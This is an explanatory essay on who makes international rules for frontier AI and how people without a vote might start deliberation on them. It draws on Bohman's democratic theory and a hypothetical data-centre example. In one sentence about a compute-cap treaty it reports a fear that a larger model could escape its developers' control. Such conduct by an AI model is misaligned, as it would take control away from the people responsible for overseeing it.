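# How people without a vote can start deliberation on international AI rules

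## Who makes international rules for frontier AI, and who has no vote on them?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Unlike software that does one job, such as sorting mail or reading X-rays, a single frontier model can write a program, explain a diagnosis and search a bank's network for weak points. A few companies in a few countries build these systems, which affect people nearly everywhere.

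Governments have started to write rules for frontier AI together because a model trained in one country can do damage in another. No world legislature exists, so the work falls to UN meetings, groups of wealthy states, summits with a new host each time, expert committees, and direct talks between the United States and China. As the law professor Chesterman points out in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), these efforts are scattered and mostly carry no legal force, while a small number of private companies decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it.

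Most of the people these rules will affect have never voted for anyone negotiating them, and some cannot vote at all. Whether they can do more than wait for the result depends partly on the difference between consultation and deliberation, which officials often confuse. Consultation means asking people for views on questions that someone else has chosen. Deliberation means discussion in which participants give and weigh reasons before a decision. A ministry that publishes a draft rule on reporting AI accidents and invites comments for six weeks is consulting. If its negotiators then argue over whether a comment gives them good reason to change the draft, they are deliberating, though the person who sent the comment may have no part in the argument and no way to raise a subject that the draft left out.

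People with a stake in such a rule may be citizens of different countries. Nurses in Kenya, Canada and the Philippines who use the same diagnostic model could share more of a stake in the rule with one another than with their neighbours. Here, an affected public means a group of people whose lives a rule affects and who see themselves as sharing that concern, whether or not they are citizens of the same country.

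### Law, promises and standards

Suppose governments want every developer to check, before release, whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid. They have three main tools for this.

Governments can require a check on frontier AI through binding law or seek it through voluntary commitments. Within a country, binding law means a statute, and a company that skips the check breaks the law and faces a regulator or a court. Between countries, it means a treaty, which binds only the states that ratify it (formally accept it as law), usually after their parliaments have reviewed it. Under a voluntary commitment, companies or states promise to do the check. A company that breaks its promise may get bad press, but nobody can fine it for the breach.

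Technical standards are the least familiar of the three. A standard is a document, usually written by specialists, that sets out how to do or measure something, such as which tasks the power-grid test should contain, how many attempts the model gets, and how to report the score. A standard is not binding on its own, but lawmakers can write it into statutes and large customers can write it into contracts. A committee's choices about test design then affect people who have never heard of the committee.

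### The bodies as they stand in December 2026

Only two of the main bodies have produced binding law. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe helped to negotiate it and may join. States that ratify it must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they have considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies, and the convention does not cover national security.

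The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, has stronger enforcement. It covers any company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and the European Commission can fine violators up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A Californian developer that changes its model to comply may well release the same version in Kenya. Kenyan users would then get a product partly shaped by EU law, although they have no vote for the European Parliament.

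International standards come mainly from two organisations, ISO and IEC, which run a joint committee on AI. Their members are national standards bodies, which cast the votes. Experts draft the standards, and many of them work for the companies that will use the result. Europe also has its own committees, which are little known but important because once the EU has formally cited one of their standards, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the AI Act.

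The other international rules are voluntary. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies that meets with the EU, agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 through its Hiroshima process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles in 2019 as a recommendation without legal force, and non-members may sign up to them. After G7 leaders met technology executives at Évian in June 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) described the meeting as a table for heads of state and chief executives "with the rest of the world looking on". Finlay runs the non-profit Partnership on AI and favours the UN's route.

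A separate series of AI summits began in Britain in 2023 and moved on to South Korea, France and, in February 2026, India. The host invites the guests, who negotiate a declaration and choose whether to sign it. Britain's summit drew 29 signatories and South Korea's 11, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. France's drew 58 countries, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The French declaration drew so many because it required so little of them. China signed, but Britain and the United States did not. Britain thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and dealt too lightly with national security, and the United States reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism.

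The summits left one working institution, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are institutes that several governments have set up to test advanced models, and they have run joint tests. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) records that the United States promoted the network's creation. The network makes no rules, but it works on how to measure danger, and many rules will have to start from those measurements.

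The UN General Assembly created two bodies in a single 2025 resolution. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for all governments, which companies and civil society also attend. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, who report to the Dialogue each year, according to the United Nations (2026). Neither body can bind a government. The first Dialogue ended with an 18-page summary by its two co-chairs. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the openness that makes the forum legitimate also makes it hard for participants to agree on anything of substance. At the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, the co-chairs are to find "common understandings", which would still fall well short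 of rules.

Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States and China had set up a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September. Only those two governments take part, largely out of public view, and their countries host most of the companies that any worldwide rule would have to cover.

### The Paris Call

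On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, some at the Élysée Palace and many by video. They produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a clear recent example of how governments and companies now make frontier AI policy together.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) has three parts. Signatories will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish the findings that are not sensitive. Developers will disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and will keep the means to shut down models under their control. Governments and companies will share warnings about serious incidents, and governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers. But developers promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and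 proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices", so a company could read the sentence as a promise to carry on as before.

There are no shared risk limits (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026), and the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's contents, but that without regulators to follow up, it would fail as earlier voluntary efforts had (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

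Macron argued in a video message that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before they can sell in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If governments took up the idea, they would turn a voluntary text into a condition of trade. That would require new laws, which would give legislators a say, but a few dozen people would already have settled the principles.

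Companies signed alongside governments, and the two look much like equals on the list. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google and Meta did not. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but neither the United States nor China signed that day. Counts of the signatories differ. Stanciuc found six states and ten companies, while the Dutch government's copy of the text, dated the same day as her article, lists nine of each. By 23 November Macron was claiming 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

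The Call was the second such text of the autumn. The leaders of Norway and Finland had launched the first, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), in September. Published by the President of the Republic of Finland, it had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They asked for mandatory testing before release and for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. The statement does not create the institution or specify the thresholds.

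### How many states take part

By late November, 32 states and the Commission backed the Norwegian and Finnish call, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology. He gave the figure before the Barbados summit, in remarks published in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. He also said 17 states backed the Paris Call, while Macron gave the number as 18 shortly afterwards.

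| Body or text | States taking part | Force of its output |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | None; the co-chairs write a summary |
| UN Scientific Panel | None; 40 individual experts | None; a yearly report |
| AI summit series | 58 signed the 2025 Paris declaration (The Brussels Times) | Voluntary |
| Network of AI institutes | 9 states and the EU at its founding in 2024 | None; shared testing methods |
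| Council of Europe convention | Open to the Council's 46 members and to others | Binding on states that ratify |
| G7 Hiroshima process | 7 and the EU | Voluntary |
| OECD principles | 38 members, plus others that sign up | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | 27 | Binding, including on foreign companies that sell in the EU |
| ISO and IEC standards | National standards bodies | Voluntary until a law or contract adopts them |
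| Norway–Finland call | 32 and the European Commission (Head Topics) | Voluntary |
| Paris Call | 18, with 11 AI leaders (dpa-AFX) | Voluntary |
| US–China dialogue | 2 | Whatever the two governments agree |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because attending a meeting is easier than signing a declaration, and signing is easier than ratifying a treaty. Still, nearly every state can attend UN meetings on AI, but their output is not binding. The AI Act, which has the heaviest penalties of these rules, comes from 27 states.

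In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven leading international initiatives and found that seven states, the members of the G7, had joined all of them, while at least a hundred had joined none. Chesterman, who was the body's principal researcher, repeats the count in his 2026 essay. It predates the Global Dialogue, the Paris Call and the Norwegian and Finnish call, so it describes the starting point rather than current participation.

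### Guterres's call for a global framework

On 23 November 2026, the UN and the government of Barbados held a summit in Bridgetown. There, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states "to develop within the next year" a framework for managing AI risk that would include all countries and rest on independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Speaking to reporters later that day, he called on states only "to begin discussions" on a framework, dpa-AFX reported.

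The difference between those two phrases matters a lot to anyone hoping for rules by late 2027. The framework's contents are also modest. According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, Guterres wants shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for each country to carry these out. Gill had already explained that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, and that governments would use it to build their own safety systems.

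Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to continue this work despite opposition from the United States. In September, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

### Three ways to have no vote

People can lack a vote on these rules for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

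Some people have no vote on these rules because their country was not invited to help write them, though it may be a democracy whose government would gladly speak for them. By Macron's count, about 175 UN members had not signed the Paris Call. The states that joined after 9 November accepted a text that others had already settled. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at a summit in Bridgetown that small states often get no chance to bring their perspective to rules that affect them. Guterres told the same summit that the most exposed countries should have a voice in shaping decisions instead of just adapting to them, according to ABC Color's *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA* (2026).

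An invitation does not put countries on an equal footing. The July Dialogue included 111 countries that, according to Guterres, had never before taken part in any discussion of AI. Their delegations faced governments with years of practice and their own testing institutes. To illustrate the difference in resources, Gill said that high-income countries have about 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

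Others have a government that takes part but does not answer to them. Bahrain signed both the Paris Call and the Norwegian and Finnish call, but its king appoints the prime minister, and Bahrainis cannot vote either of them out. Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates signed the September text, and China takes part in nearly every forum that will admit it. Each such signature adds a state to the total without adding a public that could reward or punish the government that signed. So the number of states taking part, even if it is 193, is a poor measure of how many people have a say.

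Stateless people, whom no state regards as its nationals, are the extreme case of people without a vote on these rules. The UN refugee agency counted about 4.4 million at the end of 2024 and believes the real number is much higher. An autocracy's diplomats can at least claim, however weakly, to represent its citizens, but no diplomat has a formal duty to represent stateless people. That would still be true if every country joined the negotiations. Many refugees are hardly better off, because they are nationals of a country whose government they fled and cannot vote where they now live.

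The last group is citizens of democracies whose negotiators act with little parliamentary control. Their elected leaders take part in the negotiations, but parliaments may have no say over what those leaders sign if it isn't legally binding. British law, for example, generally requires the government to lay a treaty before Parliament before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can hold up ratification. That duty applies only to agreements that bind the country under international law. The Paris Call is not binding, so Britain's prime minister could sign it without laying it before Parliament. Its text never mentions parliaments.

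This is the mildest of the three complaints, because these citizens do have a vote and a promise with no legal force may be too slight to need a parliament's approval. Canadians who dislike what Mark Carney signed can vote his party out at the next election, and opposition members can question his ministers long before that. But an election settles dozens of issues at once, and a clause about testing frontier models is unlikely to be among those that decide it. The argument about approval also weakens if Macron gets his way on market access, because the voluntary text would then have fixed the terms before any legislature had discussed them. By contrast, the European Parliament debated and amended the EU's AI Act before it became law, so voters in 27 countries had elected some of the people who wrote it.

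## How does starting a deliberation differ from being consulted?

Officials who want to give people without a vote some part in a decision usually consult them. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) says that consultation is becoming a standard recommendation for public-sector AI projects, in the EU and beyond, but that real sharing of power with citizens is still at an early stage.

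The philosopher James Bohman thought that consultation could never be enough, however well officials ran it. In *Democracy Across Borders* (2007), which he later summarised in *Introducing democracy across borders* (2010), he argued that citizens must have the effective power to initiate deliberation, including deliberation on the rules themselves. He called this threshold the democratic minimum. His main example was the European Union, and he wasn't writing about AI, but he was asking about rules made beyond the reach of the people who live under them.

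### Why consultation falls short

A government that cannot do a job itself appoints an agent, who soon knows far more about the job than the government does. *Democratizing the Transnational Polity* (Bohman, 2007) describes a "reversal of control", in which those who gave the orders can no longer check on those who carry them out. Clients of bankers and brokers were once in the same position, and legislators had to step in because the clients were too scattered to protect themselves.

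Testing frontier AI fits this pattern well. A minister can sign an agreement on testing but is unlikely to know whether forty hacking tasks are enough to show that a model is dangerous, and will probably ask the testers. Voters are one step further removed than the minister, and a stateless person has no place in this chain.

Bohman treats such authority as a source of domination, an idea he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Domination means being subject to another's power to interfere without having any control over that power, whether or not anyone uses it. Bohman applies the idea to whole peoples as well as individuals, and adds that the power that matters is the power to change other people's rights and duties. Even if an official uses this power rationally, impartially, under published rules and for the common good, it is still domination if the people affected have no remedy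 and no effective way to influence its use.

So better experts and kinder officials would not satisfy Bohman. Even if a committee writes a good test for dangerous models, he thinks it matters that nobody in Nairobi could have asked for a different one, because a person's standing should not depend on the good will of others. Some readers may find this too strict, but it seems right. It is also easier to accept for AI than for, say, the rules on aircraft parts, because the committees that write AI rules have hardly any record to trust.

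People can talk to one another across borders. The nurses in Kenya, Canada and the Philippines could compare the mistakes that their diagnostic model makes, publish a list and get it into the newspapers. Bohman values this kind of exchange highly, because people who argue together in public come to treat one another as entitled to speak and to be spoken to. But he calls today's cross-border publics weak, because they can move general opinion and then have to hope that someone with authority notices. Campaign groups often take up the matter for them, though he doubts that these largely self-appointed organisations can stand in for a public.

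Consultation at least gives people a way to reach officials, but Bohman objects to a well-known example of it. In *The Law of Peoples*, the philosopher John Rawls imagined a society that is decent without being democratic. The political philosopher Joshua Cohen explains in *Is there a human right to democracy* that such a society lets people express a range of opinions, including dissent, and ensures that someone represents everyone's fundamental interests. It may also have an official religion and restrict who can hold office on religious grounds. Cohen, too, says that this kind of consultation falls short of democracy.

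Bohman objects that the rulers have decided beforehand which reasons count, for instance only those that fit one reading of a religious tradition. Anyone who argues in other terms is not heard, and everyone else is "merely consulted on terms that they cannot alter".

AI companies have run consultations with some of the same faults. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, the Australian legal scholars Cohen and Suzor (2024) draw on interviews with people who work in AI. They report that commercial labs tend to consult the public on quick, narrow questions and seldom when deciding which problem to work on. Anthropic went further when it recruited 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for its model Claude and to propose some of their own. But the company running such an exercise usually picks the subject and decides which recommendations are feasible.

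### The power to begin

Bohman takes his alternative from Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who fled Nazi Germany and was stateless for more than a decade. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, she equated political freedom with the ability to begin something. Bohman (2007), in *Institutional reform and democratic legitimacy*, quotes her calling this ability "the supreme human capacity" and explains it through an old contrast between a citizen and a slave.

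On Bohman's view, a slave is unfree even if her master asks her opinion about the harvest and follows it, because she can only respond to what other people start, while a citizen can raise a subject that nobody in charge wanted to discuss. A mild master doesn't change this, although, as Isaiah Berlin pointed out, a liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects a large measure of personal freedom, conceivably more than some democracies would.

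Arendt counted revolutions among human beginnings. Bohman narrows the idea of beginning to starting a deliberation, which citizens can do in two ways. They can place an item on an open agenda, so that others have to discuss it with them, or they can amend the basic framework, meaning the rules that assign rights and duties. If the nurses could make the ISO and IEC committee on AI standards discuss how often diagnostic models misread notes in Swahili, they would be using the agenda. If they could make it discuss why only national standards bodies have a vote there, they would be working on the framework.

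People who can add items but cannot change the framework may lose every time, because the framework determines who votes on the items. In *From Self-Legislation to Self-Determination* (2014), Bohman writes that the power to amend the framework is also not enough by itself, and that what counts is whether a person can make a claim "about which others will genuinely deliberate".

Bohman wants many bodies at many levels to share the power to start deliberation, so not everyone on earth has to deliberate about everything. He borrows the term "quasi-open agenda" from the political scientist Robert Dahl. A body's agenda is quasi-open when people who belong to several overlapping communities can use their membership in one to place an item on the agenda of another. His nearest real example is the European Court of Human Rights, where a foreigner in Europe can bring a case without being a citizen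 of any EU state. In one case against Austria, a foreign resident's claim helped to extend social security benefits to non-citizens. Judges heard the case, so it wasn't quite a public deliberation, but a person without a vote had started it.

David Held proposed something in the direction of an elected world parliament, a framework of cosmopolitan law above all states. Bohman saw a dilemma in it, because someone must decide what the framework's rights mean in practice. If judges decide, the process looks undemocratic. If a world legislature decides, it overrides other elected legislatures without having a better claim to speak for the people.

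### The vicious circle

Somebody has to grant the public the power to start a deliberation, and the obvious candidates are the same bodies that have kept the public out. Bohman saw a vicious circle here, because a political order may be too undemocratic to propose its own reform. His example was the European Union. In the early 2000s its heads of government set up a convention to draft a constitution, partly because voters found the Union remote, but ordinary citizens had no real part in deciding what the draft should address. French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution in 2005. In Bohman's reading, they did so because rejecting it was the only power they had.

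The same could happen with AI rules. The governments that already have seats would decide whether people without seats may raise anything, and they have little reason to hurry.

The political theorist Iris Marion Young posed the puzzle that democracy must already be just to promote justice. Bohman's first answer is that citizens can start from an unjust order, and need only enough standing to make claims that others will consider. They can then use that standing to win more of it. He concedes that this minimum standing comes in degrees and that a democracy that provides it may still treat people unjustly.

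Bohman also distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy that people tend to lump together. A reform has formal legitimacy if someone with official authority started it, popular legitimacy if the people had a real chance to shape it or vote on it, and deliberative legitimacy if citizens gave one another reasons during the process. A reform can begin with only formal legitimacy and gain the other two later. If the existing institutions are illegitimate, he allows that it can begin without any formal legitimacy.

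His example is British Columbia, where the provincial premier started the process by empowering randomly chosen residents to design a new voting system. All citizens then voted on their proposal.

The example is a little awkward for him, though. The residents had far more influence than people who answer a questionnaire, but the premier chose the subject. The government also required 60% approval, and the proposal failed in 2005 with just under 58%.

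The minimum explains how a little power can grow, but is much less clear about where that power first comes from. In a later reply to critics, Bohman named two likely sources: democratic states that pool their sovereignty, and people who build publics across borders. For AI, this means a few willing governments could open a route into bodies they run, without waiting for the United States or China to agree.

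### Three less demanding answers

Other theorists have asked for less. John Dryzek looks for global democracy mainly in public spheres, where people argue outside official bodies and can protest without anyone's permission. He looks there because, on his account, every state must keep its economy growing, maintain order and preserve its legitimacy, and these needs limit how far officials can respond to the public. Investors who can move their money abroad tighten these limits further, for example when governments compete for data centres.

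Bohman accepts that it sometimes works. He cites the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, a treaty that OECD governments were negotiating in the 1990s, which campaigners helped to defeat mostly by publicising its contents. But getting a text written is different from stopping one. Bohman complains that Dryzek gives no clear account of how powerless people turn their claims into something that institutions must act on. Buckinx (2009), reviewing Bohman's book, thought it a useful corrective to Dryzek on this point. The complaint applies especially to frontier AI, where people may be objecting that no rule exists, because campaigners can embarrass a committee over a bad draft more easily than over a subject it has never taken up.

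Allen Buchanan asks for accountability. He defends representative institutions as the most reliable protection for basic human rights, and accepts that the international system may sometimes have to prioritize protecting those rights over building democracy. In *Introducing democracy across borders*, Bohman associates him with a minimal version of international democracy, based on transparency, that might be more feasible than a political community across borders. Feasibility matters a great deal here. The Paris Call already promises some transparency, but nothing in it lets affected people raise a matter.

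Bohman replies to Buchanan that if democracy is itself a human right, trading it away to protect human rights is a contradiction. This argument works only for people who accept that democracy is a human right. Rawls thought a society could respect human rights without being democratic, so he would see no contradiction. Bohman's reply about timing is stronger. Accountability mostly concerns what officials have already done, whereas the power to start a deliberation is forward-looking and lets people ask whether those officials should have the job at all.

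Pettit's view is closest to Bohman's. He holds that power stops dominating people when they can challenge it and it has to track their interests. Cohen and Suzor apply this to AI companies. An orderly discussion can reach a consensus because the organisers left out awkward people or subjects, and a challenge from outside can expose the omission. Cohen and Suzor argue that challengers need the ability to organise, independent sources of information, and a separation of powers, so that the people who make a decision don't also judge complaints about it.

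According to Bohman, Pettit treats domination too much as a mistake, as though officials had merely misread the public interest. Bohman asks who is entitled to say what that interest is, and he thinks a public partly forms its view of it by deliberating. In practice, challenging decisions and starting deliberation overlap, since a successful challenge can force a new subject onto an agenda, and Cohen and Suzor want challenge alongside deliberation. The main difference is that a challenger needs an existing decision, so a nurse has nothing to appeal against if nobody has decided anything about diagnostic models in Swahili.

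### The critics of 2010

Five critics responded to Bohman's book in *Book symposium on Bohman's Democracy* (2010), published in the journal *Ethics & Global Politics*. Cristina Lafont's criticism was the most damaging, perhaps because she agreed with so much of the rest. She too thought that consultation and protest were not enough, but she argued that Bohman overrated what starting a deliberation can achieve. Deliberation doesn't settle anything by itself. When Europeans argue in public, politicians pay attention partly because Europeans also vote. Without some such influence over the decision, a public that starts a deliberation can only hope that officials will listen, just as it would if it were consulted. Lafont also wanted to know who would have which powers in which institution, since a right that leaves this open may have no effect in practice.

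Bohman answered Lafont with the example of an enlightened despot who lets his people vote among candidates he has approved, as Soviet citizens voted from party lists. The people take part in a decision but control very little because they cannot influence the agenda. This example counters the claim that voting is sufficient, but Lafont had said only that some control over outcomes is necessary. Bohman partly conceded Lafont's point. He described how people might go from talking freely to placing an item on an institution's agenda, and then to influencing the decision. He left open how they could get decisions that anyone would enforce.

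In *Agency, political economy, and the transnational democratic ideal* (2010), Brendan Hogan asked how much freedom people still have to initiate deliberation when markets have captured governments, and whether an environmental catastrophe might require a global arbiter that could overrule some communities. Bohman replied that institutions built the global market and democracies promote it, so people can also change it through institutions, with obstruction and collective action where necessary. He was more guarded about a global arbiter, allowing only that global democracy might be valuable as a way to avoid terrible evils. Hogan's doubt about capture also applies to a forum like the Paris Call, where companies sign alongside governments.

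Hogan also noticed that Bohman's theory is supposed to open everything to deliberation but seems to exempt the requirement of openness itself from revision. If citizens could rewrite every rule, they could also abolish the power to begin deliberation, and Bohman cannot allow that without contradicting himself.

The other exchanges mattered less. Alan Gilbert found the scheme hardly democratic and put his hopes in social movements, and Bohman answered him much as he had answered Dryzek. Mark Warren, the friendliest of the five, wanted to add voting and obstruction to the list of people's powers, and Bohman agreed. R.B.J. Walker doubted that "transnational" described anything that "international" did not. Bohman replied with the example of EU citizenship, which gives people a standing of their own beyond their state.

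### Five tests for a route

Bohman relies heavily on the word "effective" but gives outsiders little help in telling an effective power from one that exists only on paper. Five tests make the difference easier to check.

Three requirements for starting a deliberation come from Bohman. His democratic minimum belongs to citizens, so the people concerned must be able to raise a matter themselves instead of waiting for a government to do it. An open agenda means the matter must reach the people who decide. Power over the framework means they can also try to change the procedure, though Hogan's point suggests that nobody may change it in a way that shuts out those who come later.

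The remaining tests are additions. Outsiders can't see whether a committee has "genuinely" deliberated, but they can see whether it owes a reasoned reply by a certain date. Officials can write reasons for a decision they made long before, so it also matters whether they can still change the rule when the reply is due. Requiring this meets part of Lafont's objection, because although it doesn't give people a vote, it excludes routes on which nothing they start could make a difference.

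| Test | What to ask | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Who may bring a matter | Can affected people file it themselves, without a government's permission? | Bohman |
| Agenda | Must the deciding body discuss it, or can staff set it aside? | Bohman |
| Answer | Does the body owe a reasoned reply by a fixed date? | Added |
| Rule | Can the body still change the rule or decision at that point? | Added |
| Procedure | Can the same people propose changes to how the route works? | Bohman |

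A route can fail one or two of these tests and still be worth having. For example, campaigners can quote a written refusal, and journalists can check it. But if affected people cannot bring a matter themselves, a route that does well on the other tests will mostly help other people.

### A village and a data centre

Suppose twelve governments set up a scheme to spread compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI systems) to countries that have little of it. A committee of officials approves sites after checking the power supply, the company's ownership and the building's security, and every member state has promised planning permission to any site that passes. In one of those states, the committee approves a data centre beside a village of 900 people, who fear that its cooling system will drain the wells they get their water from.

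The scheme does hold consultations. Its secretariat posted the application online for thirty days and asked whether the site met the security criteria. The villagers sent 214 comments, nearly all about water. The secretariat thanked them, classified the comments as out of scope and told the committee that the consultation was complete.

Under the scheme's charter, only member governments may bring a matter to the committee. The villagers' energy ministry invited the company in, so it is unlikely to bring their complaint. The scheme would pass the first test if, for example, any fifty people who live near a site could file a complaint directly.

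Even then, the secretariat might reject their file because the criteria don't mention water. To pass the agenda test, the committee itself would have to discuss any properly filed matter at its next meeting, whether or not the criteria covered it. The committee would then have to deal with the villagers' question about water, instead of having them answer its own question about security.

An answer would state, by a fixed date, what the committee expects to happen to the wells and on what evidence, so "The committee has noted these concerns" would not count as one.

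Whether the rule can change depends on timing. Once the state has issued the permit and the company has poured the foundations, the committee may be able to add a water limit for later sites but not for this one. The scheme would then only partly pass the test, because the village needs a limit on this site. The scheme could pause construction while a file is open, but the company would object, with some reason, that any fifty people could then hold up any project.

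The villagers might decide that the main problem is that the committee is made up of energy and security officials, and want seats for people who live near the sites. Amending the charter requires a unanimous vote of the twelve governments, which is hard to get. The scheme could still pass the procedure test if the villagers could put their amendment before the governments and have it discussed, but it fails if only a government can propose one.

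Dryzek's approach would have the villagers protest in public and look for allies near other sites, and the company might well give up. If it did, the villagers would have won without the scheme passing any test, and the next village would have to start again. Buchanan's approach would put more weight on an open file and on officials who have to explain their decisions. Pettit's could give the village an ombudsman with the power to cancel an approval that ignored its interests. Since this village already has an approval to challenge, the ombudsman might be a quicker remedy than anything Bohman proposes. An ombudsman would be less useful to a village that wanted the scheme to consider something new, such as sharing the centre's waste heat with its neighbours.

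The power to start a deliberation also doesn't let the villagers veto the centre, so they could lose even if the procedure works perfectly. The committee might hear their whole case about the wells, tighten its criteria for the future, and let this centre go ahead because it judged the risk to be small. A town a few miles away, across a border and outside the scheme, might draw on the same groundwater. Whether its people could join the fifty who file depends on how the scheme defines who is affected.

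## Who counts as affected by a rule on frontier AI?

The town across the border from the data centre draws on the village's groundwater, so its people clearly have a stake. Everyone who will use the models trained at the centre also has a stake, though a weaker one. A route open to affected people needs a way to identify them, and political theorists have argued for decades about who should count.

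The best-known answer is the all-affected principle, the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to a Roman legal maxim that what touches all in a similar way needs the approval of all. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern form in 1970. He thought nobody was likely to find a better general rule of inclusion, but he immediately saw a problem with it. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much, and Dahl couldn't quite dismiss the idea.

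The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, under which rule-makers owe a say only to people who are subject to the rule's authority. The two principles often lead to the same conclusion, for example that parliaments were wrong to make laws for women while denying them the vote. They lead to different conclusions when a decision hurts or helps people who are not subject to it, as rules on frontier AI often will.

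### One rule and five groups of people

Suppose thirty governments, including the United States and China, are negotiating a treaty to cap the amount of computing a developer can use in a single training run. A training run is the long computation, often spread over tens of thousands of chips, that turns data into a working model. Only a handful of companies could reach the cap. Supporters fear that a much larger model could escape its developers' control or help someone shut down a country's hospitals. Opponents point to the discoveries a larger model might make.

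The cap would affect people in very different positions. An engineer in San Francisco runs the jobs it would forbid. A woman in Nairobi labels data, mostly by grading models' answers, for a contractor that may lose orders. A man in Bolivia has chronic Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that existing drugs often fail to cure, and a larger model might have led researchers to a better one. A shopkeeper in Dhaka has no connection to the AI industry but would suffer if a model caused a catastrophe. People not yet born would inherit the damage or the discoveries. Kenya, Bolivia and Bangladesh are not among the thirty governments.

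Under the all-subjected principle, the engineer has the clearest claim. A regulator could fine her company for a run above the limit, while the treaty would place no duty on anyone in the other four groups. This might matter because, as Miller (2020) explains in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, an authority that opens some options in a person's life and closes others, backed by force, may come to dominate her, and a voice and a vote give her some protection. A decision that only changes her prospects doesn't have that kind of power over her.

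The result is still uncomfortable, because the patient has no claim, while the engineer can already vote for the government that would sign the treaty and her employer has lobbyists. A voluntary cap would have an even odder result. A pledge binds nobody, so nobody would be subject to it or could demand a say in writing it, even if governments later made it a condition of trade.

Other theorists read subjection more broadly. In *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010), Abizadeh argues that foreigners are subject to a state's border controls and should have a right to take part in making them. If the thirty governments enforced the cap by restricting sales of advanced chips, a university in Nairobi that could no longer buy them would be in a similar position. The philosopher Nancy Fraser once accepted the all-affected principle but gave it up because almost everything affects everyone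 if one follows the effects far enough. In *Scales of Justice* (2008), she instead gave standing to everyone subject to a "governance structure", which for her included bodies such as the World Trade Organization. An agency running a worldwide cap might then owe the data worker and the patient a hearing, because it would set some of the ground rules they live under.

The political theorist Robert Goodin had pointed out that states now make terrorism and drug trafficking crimes wherever anyone commits them, so nearly everyone on earth is subject to foreign laws. Miller replies that hardly anyone outside the United States knew this, and that a purely hypothetical threat doesn't shape a person's life. But he concedes that subjection can be too narrow a test. If his residents' association decides to plant trees, he should be able to give his view, though nobody is coercing him. Goodin and Arrhenius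 (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the all-subjected principle may work best as part of the all-affected principle, which has to supplement it anyway.

### How "affected" grows to mean everyone

Goodin identified a circularity in the all-affected principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Whether the Bolivian patient loses a possible medicine depends on whether the governments adopt the cap, which depends partly on who takes part in the decision. So nobody can identify the affected people until the negotiators have decided, and by then it is too late to include them.

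Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom the decision might possibly affect. The negotiators might choose a strict cap, a loose one or none, and each would affect different people. They could also have discussed a different measure, such as a tax on chips, so the people it would have affected count too. Goodin concluded that, in principle, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. Where that was not feasible, he considered second-best remedies such as compensation. For example, the thirty governments might pay for research on Chagas disease in case the cap delayed a cure.

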